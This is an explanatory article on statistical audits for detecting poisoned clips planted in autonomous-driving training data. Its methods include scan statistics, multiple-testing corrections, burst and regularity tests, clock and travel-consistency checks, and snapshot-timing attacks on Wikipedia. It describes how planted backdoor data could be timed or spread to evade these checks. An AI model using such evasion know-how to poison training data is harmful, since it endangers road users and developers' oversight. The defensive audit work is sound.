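The broad group of dusk scenes has 10,000 clips, against 9,750 expected. The standard deviation is about 99, so the excess of 250 is about 2.5 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.006. This is weak evidence because few traffic baselines are accurate to 3%, and a baseline 3% too low would more than account for the excess.

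The exact subgroup, in which a person steps out between parked vans and the car does not slow down, has 270 clips against 20 expected. This is 56 standard deviations above the expected count, and the Poisson probability of 270 or more clips is about 6 × 10^-199. Even if the true expected count were 60, chance would not be a credible explanation.

But the auditor doesn't know to test this subgroup. The attacker might equally have planted cyclists at roundabouts or lorries in tunnels. An auditor who tests enough subgroups will find large excesses by chance, so the test has to account for the search.

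### The scan statistic

A scan statistic searches many windows or subgroups for the largest excess and corrects for having searched so many. Epidemiologists use one by the biostatistician Martin Kulldorff to look for disease outbreaks. Their expected counts usually depend on each area's population, and Northern Kentucky University's *Kulldorff's Spatial Scan Statistic* gives population size as an example. For driving data, expected counts depend on exposure instead.

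The auditor first divides the dataset into small cells, such as "dusk, dry road, parked vans, car keeps its speed". Each cell has an observed count c and an expected count b. Under the null model, the probability of the observed count is:

e^(−b) b^c / c!

The alternative is that some subgroup S, made up of several cells, has too many clips, so that every expected count inside S should be multiplied by the same number q, which is greater than 1. Dividing the probability under this alternative by the probability under the null model gives q^c e^(b − qb) for one cell, because the other terms cancel. If C and B are the total observed and expected counts in S, multiplying the ratios for all its cells gives:

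q^C e^(B − qB)

The natural logarithm of this is C log q + B − qB. Its slope with respect to q is C/q − B, which is zero when q = C/B. The multiplier that best fits the data is therefore the observed count divided by the expected count. Putting it back into the formula gives the score:

F(S) = C log(C/B) + B − C

The score is zero if C is no larger than B. Neill (2009) calls this score the expectation-based Poisson statistic in *An empirical comparison of spatial scan statistics for outbreak detection*. The broad dusk group scores 3.2 and the exact subgroup scores 453.

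Kulldorff's own version compares the inside of S with everything outside it. The alternative has one multiplier for the inside and another for the outside, while the null model has a single multiplier for the whole dataset. The best multipliers are again observed counts divided by expected ones. The terms without logarithms add up to the total count under both hypotheses, so they cancel, leaving:

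F(S) = C log(C/B) + (C_all − C) log[(C_all − C)/(B_all − B)] − C_all log(C_all/B_all)

C_all and B_all are the totals for the whole dataset, and the score is zero unless C/B is higher inside S than outside. Scanning only the 10,000 dusk clips would give the exact subgroup a score of about 449, almost the same as before.

This version is safer when the baseline is doubtful. If every expected count is 10% too low, all the ratios rise together and the score does not change. For the same reason, it can miss an excess that affects nearly everything. Neill added simulated outbreaks to real hospital and pharmacy data from Allegheny County in the United States. When an outbreak raised cough-medicine sales in every postcode, Kulldorff's statistic detected 15% to 61% of these outbreaks, depending on how the expected counts were calculated. The expectation-based version detected 98% to 99% when it allowed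 for the season. For smaller outbreaks in the same data, Kulldorff's statistic was as good or slightly faster. Planted clips would normally be a small part of a dataset, so Kulldorff's statistic should suit an audit well. Auditors could also copy Neill's experiment by adding fake clusters of different sizes to a real dataset and finding the smallest that the scan detects.

No simple formula gives the probability of the highest score among many overlapping subgroups, so software estimates it by simulation. It generates an artificial dataset from the null model, runs the whole search on it, and saves only the best score. It does this R times and then calculates:

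p = (R_beat + 1) / (R + 1)

R_beat is the number of artificial datasets whose best score is higher than the real subgroup's score. If none of 999 artificial datasets scores higher, the p-value is 0.001. Because each artificial dataset went through the same search, the p-value already accounts for the number of subgroups. The test requires running the scan a thousand times.

### Searching combinations of attributes

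Suppose each clip has six attributes, such as weather and type of parked vehicle, and each attribute has ten possible values. A subgroup can include one or more values for each attribute, such as "vans or lorries, at dusk or at night". There are 1,023 ways to choose at least one of ten values, so six attributes give 1,023^6, or about 10^18, subgroups, which is too many to score one by one.

Neill (2012), in *Fast subset scan for spatial pattern detection*, proved that most of these checks are unnecessary. For a single attribute, the software divides the observed number of clips by the expected number for each value, then sorts the values by that ratio from highest to lowest. The best-scoring selection is always the top value or an unbroken run of values starting from the top, so ten values require ten checks instead of 1,023.

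For example, imagine clips in which a person steps out from behind a parked vehicle and the car does not slow down. The observed and expected counts are 270 and 20 for vans, 12 and 10 for lorries, 95 and 90 for cars, and 7 and 10 for buses. That is already the right order, so the software adds one type at a time:

| Vehicles included | Observed | Expected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vans | 270 | 20 | 453 |
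| Vans, lorries | 282 | 30 | 380 |
| Vans, lorries, cars | 377 | 120 | 175 |
| Vans, lorries, cars, buses | 384 | 130 | 162 |

Vans alone score highest, and the software doesn't need to test "vans and buses". Suppose the best selection included cars but left out lorries, which have a higher ratio. Neill showed that either removing the cars or adding the lorries would give a score at least as high. Repeating such changes leads to a selection that skips nothing in the sorted list. The proof covers both Poisson scores because both rise with the observed count and are convex in the two totals.

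With several attributes, the software fixes the values of all but one, finds the best selection for that one, and moves on to the next. *Efficient Discovery of Heterogeneous Quantile Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2018) uses this step to find the people whom a treatment affects most. *Sparsity-based Feature Selection for Anomalous Subgroup Discovery* (2022) first narrows the list of attributes, then repeats a similar scan until the result stops changing. With six attributes of ten values each, a round needs only 60 checks. The search can stop at a subgroup that no change to a single attribute would improve, even though a better one exists, so auditors should repeat it from many random starting points.

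A scan of this kind can find only what the attributes describe. Suppose the dataset has 2,000 clips of people stepping out between vans, against 1,750 expected, and nobody has calculated whether the car slowed down. The best score available is then about 17 instead of 453. If the labels also say "parked vehicle" without giving the type, it falls further. Auditors should therefore calculate the car's response from its movement log before they scan. (Scans over features that a neural network computes can cover attributes that nobody labelled.)

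### Correcting for a million tests

An auditor may test a fixed list of subgroups instead of running a scan. If the list has a million subgroups and the data is clean, a p-value threshold of 0.05 will produce about 50,000 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 5 × 10^-8 and keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5% or less. Under a Poisson model, a subgroup with 20 expected clips would need at least 49 to be flagged. The corrected test easily flags the exact subgroup but not the broad dusk group, since about 6,000 of a million clean subgroups would look at least as unusual as the dusk group.

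A second approach controls the false-discovery rate, the average share of flagged subgroups that are false alarms. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the kth one with this limit:

k × 0.05 / 1,000,000

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks the subgroups from smallest p-value to largest, finds the last one whose p-value is within the limit for its rank, and flags that subgroup and all those above it. If it flags 1,000 subgroups, the limit for the last one is 5 × 10^-5, a thousand times looser than Bonferroni, and about 50 of the 1,000 may be false alarms. This is reasonable if a flag only means that someone will watch a few clips. An auditor who intends to accuse a supplier should use Bonferroni.

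Overlapping subgroups complicate the second approach. The planted clips also belong to "vans at dusk", "vans on dry roads" and thousands of other combinations, many of which will raise alarms. Each alarm increases k, which loosens the limit for unrelated subgroups and allows more false alarms about clips that weren't planted. The procedure's guarantee also holds only for independent tests and certain kinds of dependence. A version valid for any overlap divides the limits by about 14 for a million tests. A scan's simulated p-value avoids this problem because the artificial datasets contain the same overlapping subgroups.

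### Clips that come in batches

The Poisson model assumes that clips occur independently, but in practice they tend to come in batches. One incident may produce several overlapping clips, and one van may pass the same school every evening. The counts then vary more than the model predicts, which statisticians call overdispersion. A negative binomial distribution allows for this with a second number, r, that sets the variance:

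variance = mean + mean² / r

With a mean of 20 and r = 5, the variance is 100, or five times the mean. The extra variation makes an enormous difference to the p-values:

| | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of 60 or more clips | 4 × 10^-13 | 0.002 |
| Clean subgroups out of a million with 60 or more | almost certainly none | about 2,000 |
| Probability of 270 or more clips | 6 × 10^-199 | 3 × 10^-21 |

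The probability of a count of 60 or more when 20 are expected is 4 in 10 trillion under the Poisson model, but about 1 in 500 under the other model. An auditor who used the Poisson model would be practically certain that something was wrong, even though thousands of subgroups with no planted or engineered data could have similar counts. The 270 clips are far too many to attribute to chance under either model.

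The gap is so large because one incident can produce several clips. If every incident produced five, 20 expected clips would mean four expected incidents, and 60 clips would mean 12. The Poisson probability of 12 or more incidents when the average is four is about 0.0009, which is unusual but far more likely than one in a trillion. Auditors can reduce the problem by counting incidents or drives instead of clips. But if an attacker cut the 250 clips from a dozen filmed scenes, counting scenes would shrink the excess from 250 to 12, so it is safest to do both counts.

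Neill (2009) measured how inaccurate p-values can be on real counts. For each day of data with no outbreak added, he calculated a p-value from 100 artificial datasets. About 5% of days should have had a p-value below 0.05. The two Poisson methods came close to this on hospital visits, but on the three sets of pharmacy sales every method flagged too many days, between 11% and 57%. Many ordinary days had the lowest possible p-value, 1/101, so a real outbreak could not have a lower one.

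Neill advises skipping the simulations if enough past data is available and setting the threshold from scores on ordinary past days. A driving developer could likewise set a threshold from the scores of earlier deliveries from trusted suppliers. This works only if those deliveries were clean. To set a threshold that one clean delivery in a thousand would exceed, the developer would need scores from several thousand deliveries.

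Modelling the variance does not automatically solve the problem. In Neill's tests, the Poisson statistic usually detected outbreaks sooner than a Gaussian statistic at the same rate of false alarms, even though Neill expected the Gaussian statistic, which estimates the variance separately for each place, to do better on overdispersed data. A Poisson score can therefore rank subgroups well even when its p-value is badly wrong.

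Auditors without enough trusted data can instead include the batches in the simulated data. *Gaussian Process Subset Scanning for Anomalous Pattern Detection in Non-iid Data* (2018) generates artificial datasets from a model in which nearby points tend to rise and fall together, then scans each one and sets the threshold from the highest scores. For driving data, a simple equivalent is to draw whole drives at random for each artificial dataset instead of single clips, so that clips from the same drive stay together.

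### Testing a pattern stated in advance

An auditor who writes down a suspicion before looking at the data needs only one test, and can keep the significance threshold at 0.05 instead of lowering it to 5 × 10^-8. *Statistically Testing Training Data for Unwanted Error Patterns using Rule-Oriented Regression* (Rass and Dallinger, 2025) proposes a method for testing such suspicions. The method is designed for tables of data, so an auditor would first have to turn each clip into a row of measurements, such as the distance to the pedestrian and how hard the car braked.

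The user writes each suspicion as an if-then rule, such as "if a person steps out close ahead between vans, then braking is weak". Fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true, turns the rule into a number for each clip. "Close", for example, might count as fully true at 5 metres, half true at 10 and false at 15. The software then fits a regression:

y = β_0 + β_1 f_1(x) + … + β_m f_m(x) + ε

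Here y is the braking, x is the clip's other measurements, each f is one rule, and ε is the error. The user also includes rules that describe normal driving. The software chooses the β's with LASSO, which penalises large values and shrinks the β's of unhelpful rules to almost nothing. It then tests whether the remaining rules explain more than chance would. Rass and Dallinger recommend a correction such as Bonferroni if there are many rules.

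If rule j turns out to matter, the software looks for the records responsible. It calculates how much of the prediction for record i comes from that rule:

ρ_ij = |β_j f_j(x_i)| / Σ_k |β_k f_k(x_i)|

It then lists the ten records with the highest values. Rass and Dallinger call this step a heuristic without a statistical foundation, so the list shows where to start looking but does not prove that those records are bad.

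Testing the car's response has a practical advantage over counting scenes, because the auditor does not need to know how often the scenes happen on the road. Of the 2,000 clips in which someone steps out between vans, 1,750 were not planted, and the car does not slow down in 20 (1.1%) of those. With the planted clips included, it does not slow down in 270 of 2,000 (13.5%). The auditor can compare this rate with the rate for people stepping out between parked cars. Triggers can still distort the result, since shadow mode may be more likely to select clips in which the driver fails to brake.

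The evidence for the method is thin. Rass and Dallinger tested it on small tables and call their software a proof of concept. In one invented set of salaries, women earned less because they were assigned less experience. Depending on its settings, the software found the rule "if gender is female then salary is low" either directly or only through other rules. On a table of Boston house prices, the default settings produced 433 significant rules, too many to be useful as alarms.

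In another test, men's salaries had the same average and variance as everyone else's but a different distribution. The software reported one of eight listed gender rules as significant, with a p-value of 0.0088. That result would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for those eight rules alone, which would lower the threshold to 0.00625. The paper also does not establish how often the method would miss real patterns. Overlapping clips would be another problem in driving data, because the regression would treat them as independent evidence.

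Stating patterns in advance also limits auditors to the ones they have thought of. To look for others, they can split the dataset in two, scan one half for suspicious subgroups, and test the best candidate once on the other half. They should keep all clips from the same drive in the same half, or near-duplicates across the halves will make the second test repeat the first result. In the running example, each half would contain about 135 clips of the exact scene, against 10 expected, which is more than enough for both steps.

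## Testing when recordings were made and submitted

A yearly count is the same whether the 250 planted clips arrived one at a time or all in one night. Counting clips by night can distinguish these cases, and it can reveal a strong excess where the yearly count shows only a weak one. The year's 10,000 dusk clips were only 2.5 standard deviations above the expected number. But an average night has about 27 dusk clips, so 277 in one night is clearly unusual, even if the auditor doesn't know which kind of dusk scene to suspect. This test would miss an attacker who spread the same clips over the year, adding less than one a night.

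### Four times for one clip

An auditor should keep four times separate, because different people and machines control them.

| Time | Where it comes from | Anomaly | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event: when the scene took place | Shadows, weather, satellite signals | Disagrees with the recording time | Edited date, reused footage, faulty clock |
| Recording: when the vehicle saved the file | The vehicle's clock | One car has overlapping recordings from different streets | Files copied between vehicles, reused vehicle number |
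| Upload: when the server received the file | The server's log | Many old clips arrive together | Bulk insertion, network backlog |
| Labelling: when a person or model saved the label | The labelling software's log | Labels change long after the rest of the batch | Tampering, new labelling rules |

Anyone who can edit a file can change its recording time. The server writes the upload time, so a driver or an outside supplier would struggle to forge it, though an employee with access to the server might not.

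The delay between recording and upload is often more useful than either time alone. Suppose 99% of a fleet's clips arrive within three days, so that two or three of every 250 ordinary clips take longer. If the planted clips have dates from 250 evenings over eleven months and all arrived on one night, nearly all of them took more than three days. A car that spent months out of network range could build up such a backlog, but it would have sent nothing else in the meantime. A car that uploaded all but one of an evening's clips the next day and the remaining one the following spring would be much harder to explain.

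Developers also search their archives for new kinds of scenes, so old footage can have a recent arrival date in the training set. In that case, the original drive should already be on the server.

### How Kleinberg's burst model works

A burst is a period when clips arrive much faster than usual. Flagging every short gap between arrivals reports many tiny bursts and breaks long ones into pieces. *Bursty and Hierarchical Structure in Streams* (Kleinberg, 2002) avoids both problems by penalizing every move to a faster rate.

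The model has a series of levels. At level 0, clips arrive at their average rate for the whole period. Each level above that is faster by a fixed factor, and a common choice is 2. Within a level, arrivals are random and the gaps follow an exponential distribution, so short gaps are common and long ones rare. The cost of a gap is the negative logarithm of its probability density, which makes unlikely gaps expensive. If x is the length of a gap divided by the average gap, its cost at level i is:

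2^i x − i log 2

A gap therefore costs x at level 0 and 2x − 0.69 at level 1, so level 1 is cheaper for any gap shorter than 0.69 of the average. Moving up one level costs log n, where n is the number of gaps, and moving down is free. (A further setting can make all upward moves cheaper or dearer.)

Suppose the 270 clips of the exact scene reached the server over a year, with 269 gaps averaging about 33 hours. Each upward move adds a penalty of 5.6. A very short gap lowers the total penalty by at most 0.69, so a burst needs at least nine short gaps to offset the move. Once a burst has begun, one gap of 1.7 times the average adds only 1.0 to the penalty for staying in it. Leaving and coming back would add 5.6, so the burst continues through that gap.

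To find the sequence of levels with the lowest total penalty, the software goes through the gaps in order. At each gap, it calculates the lowest total for a sequence ending at each level, using the totals from the previous gap. After the last gap, it picks the lowest total and traces back the choices that led to it. Kleinberg never needed more than 25 levels. If 250 of the 270 clips arrived during one eight-hour night, the gaps between them would average under two minutes, about a thousandth of the average for the year, and the sequence with the lowest penalty would reach level 10.

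An auditor pulling clips for review should include the one just before the change of level. *kleinberg {bursts}*, Binder's documentation for an R version of the method, dates the start of a burst to that earlier event so that the burst includes the first unusually short gap. The model also requires every gap to be longer than zero, which is a problem when a server gives a whole batch the same timestamp.

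Kleinberg has a second version for batches, which looks at the share of relevant items in each one. If R of all D clips show the scene, the ordinary share is R/D, and level 1 doubles it. For a night with d clips, r of them relevant, the saving from being at level 1 is approximately:

r log 2 − d R/D

An average night brings 27,400 clips. Adding the 250 planted clips saves about 173 nats, and specifying the burst takes only 5.9 nats (the natural logarithm of 365, the number of nights).

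Neither version gives a p-value. An auditor can get one by drawing 270 clips at random from the whole dataset, finding their strongest burst, and repeating this many times, as with the scan statistic.

### Innocent bursts

Upload batches are the easiest innocent explanation for a burst to rule out. Suppose a depot loses its connection and then sends ten nights' worth of clips at once, 274,000 in all, including 274 dusk scenes. The version of the test based on gaps would report a burst of dusk scenes, but the version based on shares would not, because dusk scenes still make up one clip in a thousand.

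Software releases are harder to distinguish from planted data because a new recording trigger can raise the share of one scene overnight. But cars rarely all install an update on the same day, so the auditor can line up each car's uploads by the number of days since its own update. A rise caused by the software should start at about day zero in every car. Planted clips should not follow that pattern unless the attacker copied it.

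A collection campaign also deliberately raises the share of one scene. Cars that keep footage for only a few hours cannot supply clips recorded months before the campaign's request date, so any clips that old in the burst are worth checking. An attacker who knew about the campaign could still add new clips while it was running.

Ordinary schedules also produce striking bursts. Kleinberg tried the method on 34,344 of his own e-mails. Messages mentioning a research grant programme bunched up in the week before one deadline and the four days before another. Messages about exams formed one long burst for each course he taught, with a shorter burst around each exam. In a separate test on the titles of database papers, "data" and "base" had bursts in the 1970s and early 1980s, largely because many researchers still wrote "database" as two words. Driving labels could easily show the same effect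 if annotators switched from "van" to "delivery vehicle".

*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and its partners, treats slow changes in data or model performance as more likely to be natural drift, and abrupt, dramatic changes as more likely to be an attack. This rule is weak for a vehicle fleet because releases and campaigns often cause abrupt changes, and a patient attacker can add one clip a day.

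### Uploads that are too evenly spaced

A script that adds clips slowly may leave the opposite sign, because independent events rarely occur at regular intervals. The Greenwood statistic, which M. Greenwood proposed in 1946 in a paper on infectious diseases, measures how even the gaps are. It divides each gap by the total time, so that the gaps add up to 1, then squares them and adds up the squares:

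G = g_1² + g_2² + … + g_m²

For example, 42 uploads have 41 gaps between them. If all the gaps are equal, G is 41 × (1/41)², or 0.024, which is the lowest possible value. If almost all the time falls in one gap, G is close to 1.

Random timing gives a value that is, on average, closer to the regular extreme than to the clustered one. The formula in *Approximating the distribution of Greenwood's statistic* (Does, Helmers and Klaassen, 1988) implies an average of 2/(m + 1) for m gaps. For 41 gaps that is 2/42, or 0.048, with a standard deviation of 0.007. With ten gaps, perfect regularity gives 0.10 and random timing averages 0.18, so a value of 0.17 is unremarkable, although it is easy to mistake for a sign of clustering.

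Royen (2010), in *The distribution of the square sum of Dirichlet random variables*, interprets G using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their average. Multiplying G by the number of gaps and subtracting 1 gives the square of this coefficient.

Suppose a script waits between 1 and 11 hours, chosen at random, before each upload. The log would look haphazard to most people. But the gaps have an average of 6 hours and a standard deviation of about 2.9 hours, so G comes out at about 0.030. To find the p-value, the auditor simulates random timing:

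1. Draw 40 random numbers between 0 and 1 and sort them. They stand for the 40 uploads between the first and the last.
2. Add 0 and 1 at the ends, take the 41 gaps, and calculate G.
3. Repeat this 9,999 times, count how many values of G are 0.030 or lower, and turn the count into a p-value as for the scan statistic.

Almost certainly none of the simulated values will be that low, which makes the p-value 0.0001. More runs would allow a smaller p-value, which an auditor who tests thousands of vehicles will need because of the correction for multiple tests.

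The simulation is useful even when the average and standard deviation are known, because a normal approximation can give a very inaccurate p-value. A value of 0.030 is about 2.5 standard deviations below the average, which would give a p-value of about 0.005 under a normal distribution, but the true probability is below one in two million. That upper limit comes from comparing volumes, since all sets of 41 gaps that add up to 1 are equally likely under random timing. Does and colleagues call the normal approximation extremely bad even for large samples, and found errors above 0.04 in the cumulative probability with as many as 250 random points. Royen calculated exact thresholds for 10 to 100 gaps, but a simulation is easier to adapt to a particular fleet.

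The test usually needs adapting because many cars upload only when they are parked at home in the evening, which makes upload rates uneven. Royen's definition handles uneven rates by replacing each time with the share of events expected by then. For a fleet, the auditor can use the share of all other uploads that had arrived by that time. The gap between two suspicious clips then depends on how many ordinary clips came between them, so nights with few uploads no longer count as long gaps.

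G does not depend on the order of the gaps. Twenty short gaps followed by 21 long ones give the same value as those gaps shuffled. Does and colleagues cite a proof that, for certain small departures from even rates, any test that ignores the order of the gaps has zero efficiency relative to the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. That test compares the running total of arrivals with the expected one. An auditor looking for a busy month should use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test or the burst model, and keep the Greenwood statistic for detecting gaps that are too regular.

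Regular gaps also have many innocent causes. A depot may upload at 2 a.m. every night, and the 30-minute collection limit in Tesla's patent would make very short gaps impossible. An attacker can pass the test by drawing the waiting times from an exponential distribution, which takes about one line of code.

### Checking clocks against the physical world

The NSA guidance tells developers to check that metadata is complete and consistent before training. In driving data, several of these checks rely on physics, so an attacker who changes one number has to change others to match.

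Shadows give a rough check on the clock. The sun's height above the horizon, h, follows from the latitude φ, the sun's position north or south of the equator δ, and the hour angle H, which is 15° for every hour before or after solar noon:

sin h = sin φ sin δ + cos φ cos δ cos H

An auditor can check a clip's timestamp against the length of its shadows, after converting clock time to solar time to allow for longitude and daylight saving. At 52° north on the spring equinox, the sun is 25.8° high at 15:00 solar time and 9.2° high at 17:00, so a two-metre post casts a shadow of 4.1 metres at 15:00 and 12.4 metres at 17:00. If the post's shadow is four metres long in a clip whose timestamp converts to 17:00, the timestamp and the footage don't match. The auditor cannot distinguish morning from afternoon, or early May from mid-August, using the sun's height alone, but the direction of the shadow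 shows whether it is morning or afternoon.

Real dusk scenes have no sun shadows, so this check can't confirm or refute when they were recorded. It may still detect daytime footage that someone darkened without removing the shadows.

Satellite receivers provide a second clock. If someone changes the date on a video but not in the satellite log, the two may differ by months. Small differences usually have harmless causes. An ordinary computer clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, so the clock in a car that spends a week in an underground garage could be off by 12 seconds. GPS time runs 18 seconds ahead of standard civil time, and a constant 18-second difference almost certainly means that a programmer forgot to convert between them. An error of exactly 1,024 weeks is also a familiar fault, because the week counter in the original GPS signal restarts after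 that many weeks.

Timestamps from different sensors can also be inconsistent. When a car turns, its motion sensor registers the rotation and the camera image shifts sideways. Software can estimate the offset between the two sensors' clocks by shifting one signal in time until it best matches the other. A drift of 20 parts per million adds only 0.2 milliseconds over a ten-second clip, too little to measure, but 0.58 seconds over eight hours. If the car does not resynchronise its clocks during the day, the offsets from that day's clips should lie close to a straight line when plotted against time. A clip far from the line may combine video from one drive with a motion log from another. This check is harder to apply to the planted clips because the car drives straight ahead at a steady speed, leaving little movement to match except bumps in the road.

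The travel check may be the hardest to evade. The auditor sorts each vehicle's clips by time and divides the distance between consecutive clips by the time between them. If a car appears in one suburb at 18:05 and in another 30 kilometres away at 18:12, it would have had to average 257 km/h. The auditor only needs to compare consecutive clips, because the straight-line distance between two points is never more than the length of a route through others. If every step is possible below a given speed, every longer journey is too. Ten million clips therefore need fewer than 10 million comparisons.

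An attacker who assigns planted clips to real cars has to know where each car was that evening to pass this check. If other recordings contradicted even a tenth of the 250 false positions, the auditor would have 25 conflicts to investigate. A replacement computer with a reused vehicle number can cause the same conflict, as can a time-zone error, which usually shifts the clock by a whole number of hours. Some developers regularly change vehicle numbers to protect drivers' privacy, which limits the check to the period when each number was in use.

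### Changes just before a snapshot

Developers usually train on a snapshot, a frozen copy of the dataset. Anyone who knows when the copy will be made can add bad data shortly beforehand and remove it afterwards. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) studied this risk for Wikipedia, which many developers use to train language models.

English Wikipedia made its snapshots on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs each copied a block of articles in numerical order, at nearly the same speed every time. The researchers could predict when an article would be copied by adding its delay in the previous snapshot to the start time of the new one. They conservatively put the average error at an hour or less. Editors took longer than an hour to undo about 32% of the edits they reversed, so a well-timed bad edit had a reasonable chance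 of ending up in the permanent copy. Allowing for edits made too early or too late, the researchers estimated that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English articles. For the other languages they tested, the figure ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%.

They made no edits themselves, and they point out that Wikipedia's limits on editing would probably keep a real attacker well below these figures. Wikipedia is also a small part of modern training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports that Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in one recent collection. Poisoning 6.5% of those documents would affect about one document in 23,000 across the collection, still a larger share than the one clip in 40,000 in the running example.

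An auditor can compare the last day before each snapshot with all other days. If a developer takes a snapshot every 30 days, about nine of the 270 clips should arrive on those last days by chance. A much larger number needs an explanation, especially if someone deleted the files or restored the old labels soon after the snapshot. Honest teams also rush to meet deadlines, so these clips' share of all clips that arrived that day is a fairer measure than their raw number. A deletion log is essential because a snapshot alone does not show what disappeared afterwards.

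Carlini and colleagues proposed two defences. Wikipedia could copy articles in random order over 24 hours, which they estimated would protect 89.5% of articles from being copied while vandalised, assuming vandalism takes 2.5 hours on average to detect. It could also hold back each snapshot while trusted editors corrected it. Allowing a day for corrections instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots. Two years later, the NSA guidance still described the snapshots as taken at known times and recommended the same two defences.

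Developers have adopted more protection against a related attack, in which someone changes files after the dataset's publisher has checked them. Many image datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy an expired domain and put new pictures there. Six datasets now publish SHA-256 hashes of the original images, and Carlini and colleagues added an option to verify these hashes in img2dataset, the most popular download tool. Three large datasets released after the first version of their paper still had no hashes.

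Rejecting every file that doesn't match its original hash can discard a lot of good data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably changed for harmless reasons such as resizing. A driving developer can avoid most of this loss by storing its own copy and hashing it at the time of the audit, so that training uses exactly the files the auditor examined.

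A waiting period before each snapshot would also give the developer time to compare new clips with late uploads from the same cars. This would help because a false position may be detectable only after the car's real recordings from the same evening arrive.

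## Testing whether measurements vary too little

A script that uploads clips at suspiciously even intervals may also fill them with driving that varies too little. If speeds, distances or braking times barely vary across a group of clips, that needs an explanation, even if no two clips are copies. Most of the evidence for this kind of test comes from scientific fraud cases, where investigators can compare suspect measurements with genuine ones.

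### Why invented numbers are too regular

People tend to underestimate how much chance varies. Four coin tosses all land the same way 12.5% of the time, but people who imagine four tosses almost never imagine that result, as Simonsohn points out in *Just post it* (2012). Someone who invents measurements is likely to make the same mistake. Someone who edits real measurements tends to remove the outliers, which also reduces the spread, according to *Can I trust this paper?*

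Simonsohn found an example in a psychology experiment in which three groups of 15 people poured hot sauce for a stranger. The groups poured very different amounts, averaging about 40, 66 and 86 grams, but their standard deviations were 25.1, 24.6 and 25.7 grams. In groups this small, each standard deviation should differ from the true value by four or five grams by chance. Simonsohn simulated the experiment 100,000 times, giving all three groups the same true standard deviation to make close matches as likely as possible. Only 1.3% of the simulations produced standard deviations as close together as the published ones. When he combined this experiment with two others from the same paper, the probability fell to 0.00015.

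### Last digits and triplicate counts in a laboratory

Pitt and Hill (2013), in *Statistical Detection of Potentially Fabricated Numerical Data*, had far more numbers to work with. They compared one research specialist's notebooks with those of nine colleagues in the same radiation laboratory, and with similar counts from three outside laboratories. The researchers counted single cells with a machine called a Coulter counter and copied the total from its display by hand. They also counted by eye the colonies that surviving cells formed on a dish. They normally made each count three times.

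The terminal-digit test looks only at the last digit of each number. A machine count usually runs to hundreds or thousands of cells, and nobody can prepare a sample precisely enough to control the final digit, so the digits 0 to 9 should be about equally common. The test compares the observed number O of each digit with the expected number E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

If all ten digits are equally likely, the chi-square statistic averages 9. About 516 of the specialist's 5,155 machine counts should have ended in each digit, but 730 ended in 2 and only 335 ended in 4.

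| Data | Digits | χ² | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine counts, specialist | 5,155 | 456.4 | too small to estimate |
| Machine counts, nine colleagues | 2,942 | 16.0 | 0.067 |
| Machine counts, first outside laboratory | 314 | 9.9 | 0.36 |
| Machine counts, second outside laboratory | 360 | 4.9 | 0.84 |
| Colonies, specialist | 3,501 | 200.7 | too small to estimate |
| Colonies, nine colleagues | 1,814 | 1.65 | 0.996 |
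| Colonies, third outside laboratory | 150 | 12.1 | 0.21 |

Pitt and Hill treat all the comparison data as normal, but the colleagues' colony digits are spread unusually evenly. Chance would produce a spread at least that even in only about one of every 250 sets. One such result among the seven sets tested isn't very alarming, but an auditor looking for too little variation might have flagged the comparison group.

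The last two digits of the specialist's counts also matched each other too often, as in 377 or 1,244. Such matches should occur in 10% of counts. They occurred in 12.3% of the specialist's counts, which has a probability below 3.3 × 10^-8 by chance, and in 9.9% of the colleagues' counts.

Pitt and Hill devised another test for the triplicate counts. Later analysis of the colonies used the average of the three counts, so someone who wanted a certain average could write it down as one of the three, then add and subtract similar amounts to get the others. One page of the specialist's notebook has counts of 93, 100 and 86, which average 93. Genuine triples sometimes contain their own average too, and the test has to allow for that. If the three counts are independent Poisson numbers with the same true mean, the probability is about 0.26 for a mean of 20, just under 0.14 for 100 and 0.03 for 2,000.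 It never exceeds 0.42. Pitt and Hill looked up the probability p_i for each triple, using the triple's average as its mean, and added the results:

expected number = Σ p_i

variance = Σ p_i (1 − p_i)

Of the specialist's 1,343 colony triples, 690 contained their own average, which is 35 standard deviations above the expected 220 (standard deviation 13.4). The colleagues had 109 such triples out of 572, against 108 expected. In the machine counts, where faking the average would have achieved less, the specialist had 173 such triples against 98 expected (a probability of 6 × 10^-13), and the colleagues had 36 against 40 expected.

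Pitt and Hill concluded that the specialist's data was not genuine. Their strongest evidence is the comparison with colleagues, who used the same counter and nearly the same procedures, and whose triples fitted the model almost exactly. The control is imperfect because few of those colleagues were running experiments at the same time as the specialist. Pitt and Hill had also noticed the patterns in some of the specialist's notebooks before they tested all of them, which makes the p-values somewhat too low, but the error is far too small to make chance a credible explanation.

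### When last digits are useful

Digit tests may work less well on data fabricated by other people. *Detection of data fabrication using statistical tools* (2019) compared 28 datasets that volunteers fabricated on request for a well-known psychology task with 21 that were presumably genuine. Digit tests did no better than chance, while tests of variance and of the relationships between variables did fairly well to excellently.

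Digit tests also make sense only for numbers that a person wrote down or rounded, such as a test driver's odometer readings or an annotator's typed estimate of a distance. Even then, honest rounding can make the digits uneven. Montag (2015), in *Identifying Odometer Fraud*, studied 250,000 Czech used-car advertisements and found that rounded readings made the standard digit tests unusable, so he developed a modified one.

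When people usually round the numbers they report, a lack of round numbers is suspicious. Data Colada, a blog that checks published research, examined an experiment in which 13,488 customers of a car insurer reported their mileage by hand. The insurer's earlier records contained many readings that ended in 00 or 000, but in the readings from the experiment, 17,500 was no more likely than 17,498. The distances driven between the two readings were also spread evenly from 0 to 50,000 miles, with nobody above 50,000. Data Colada concluded that someone had produced the later readings with a random-number generator, but could not tell who.

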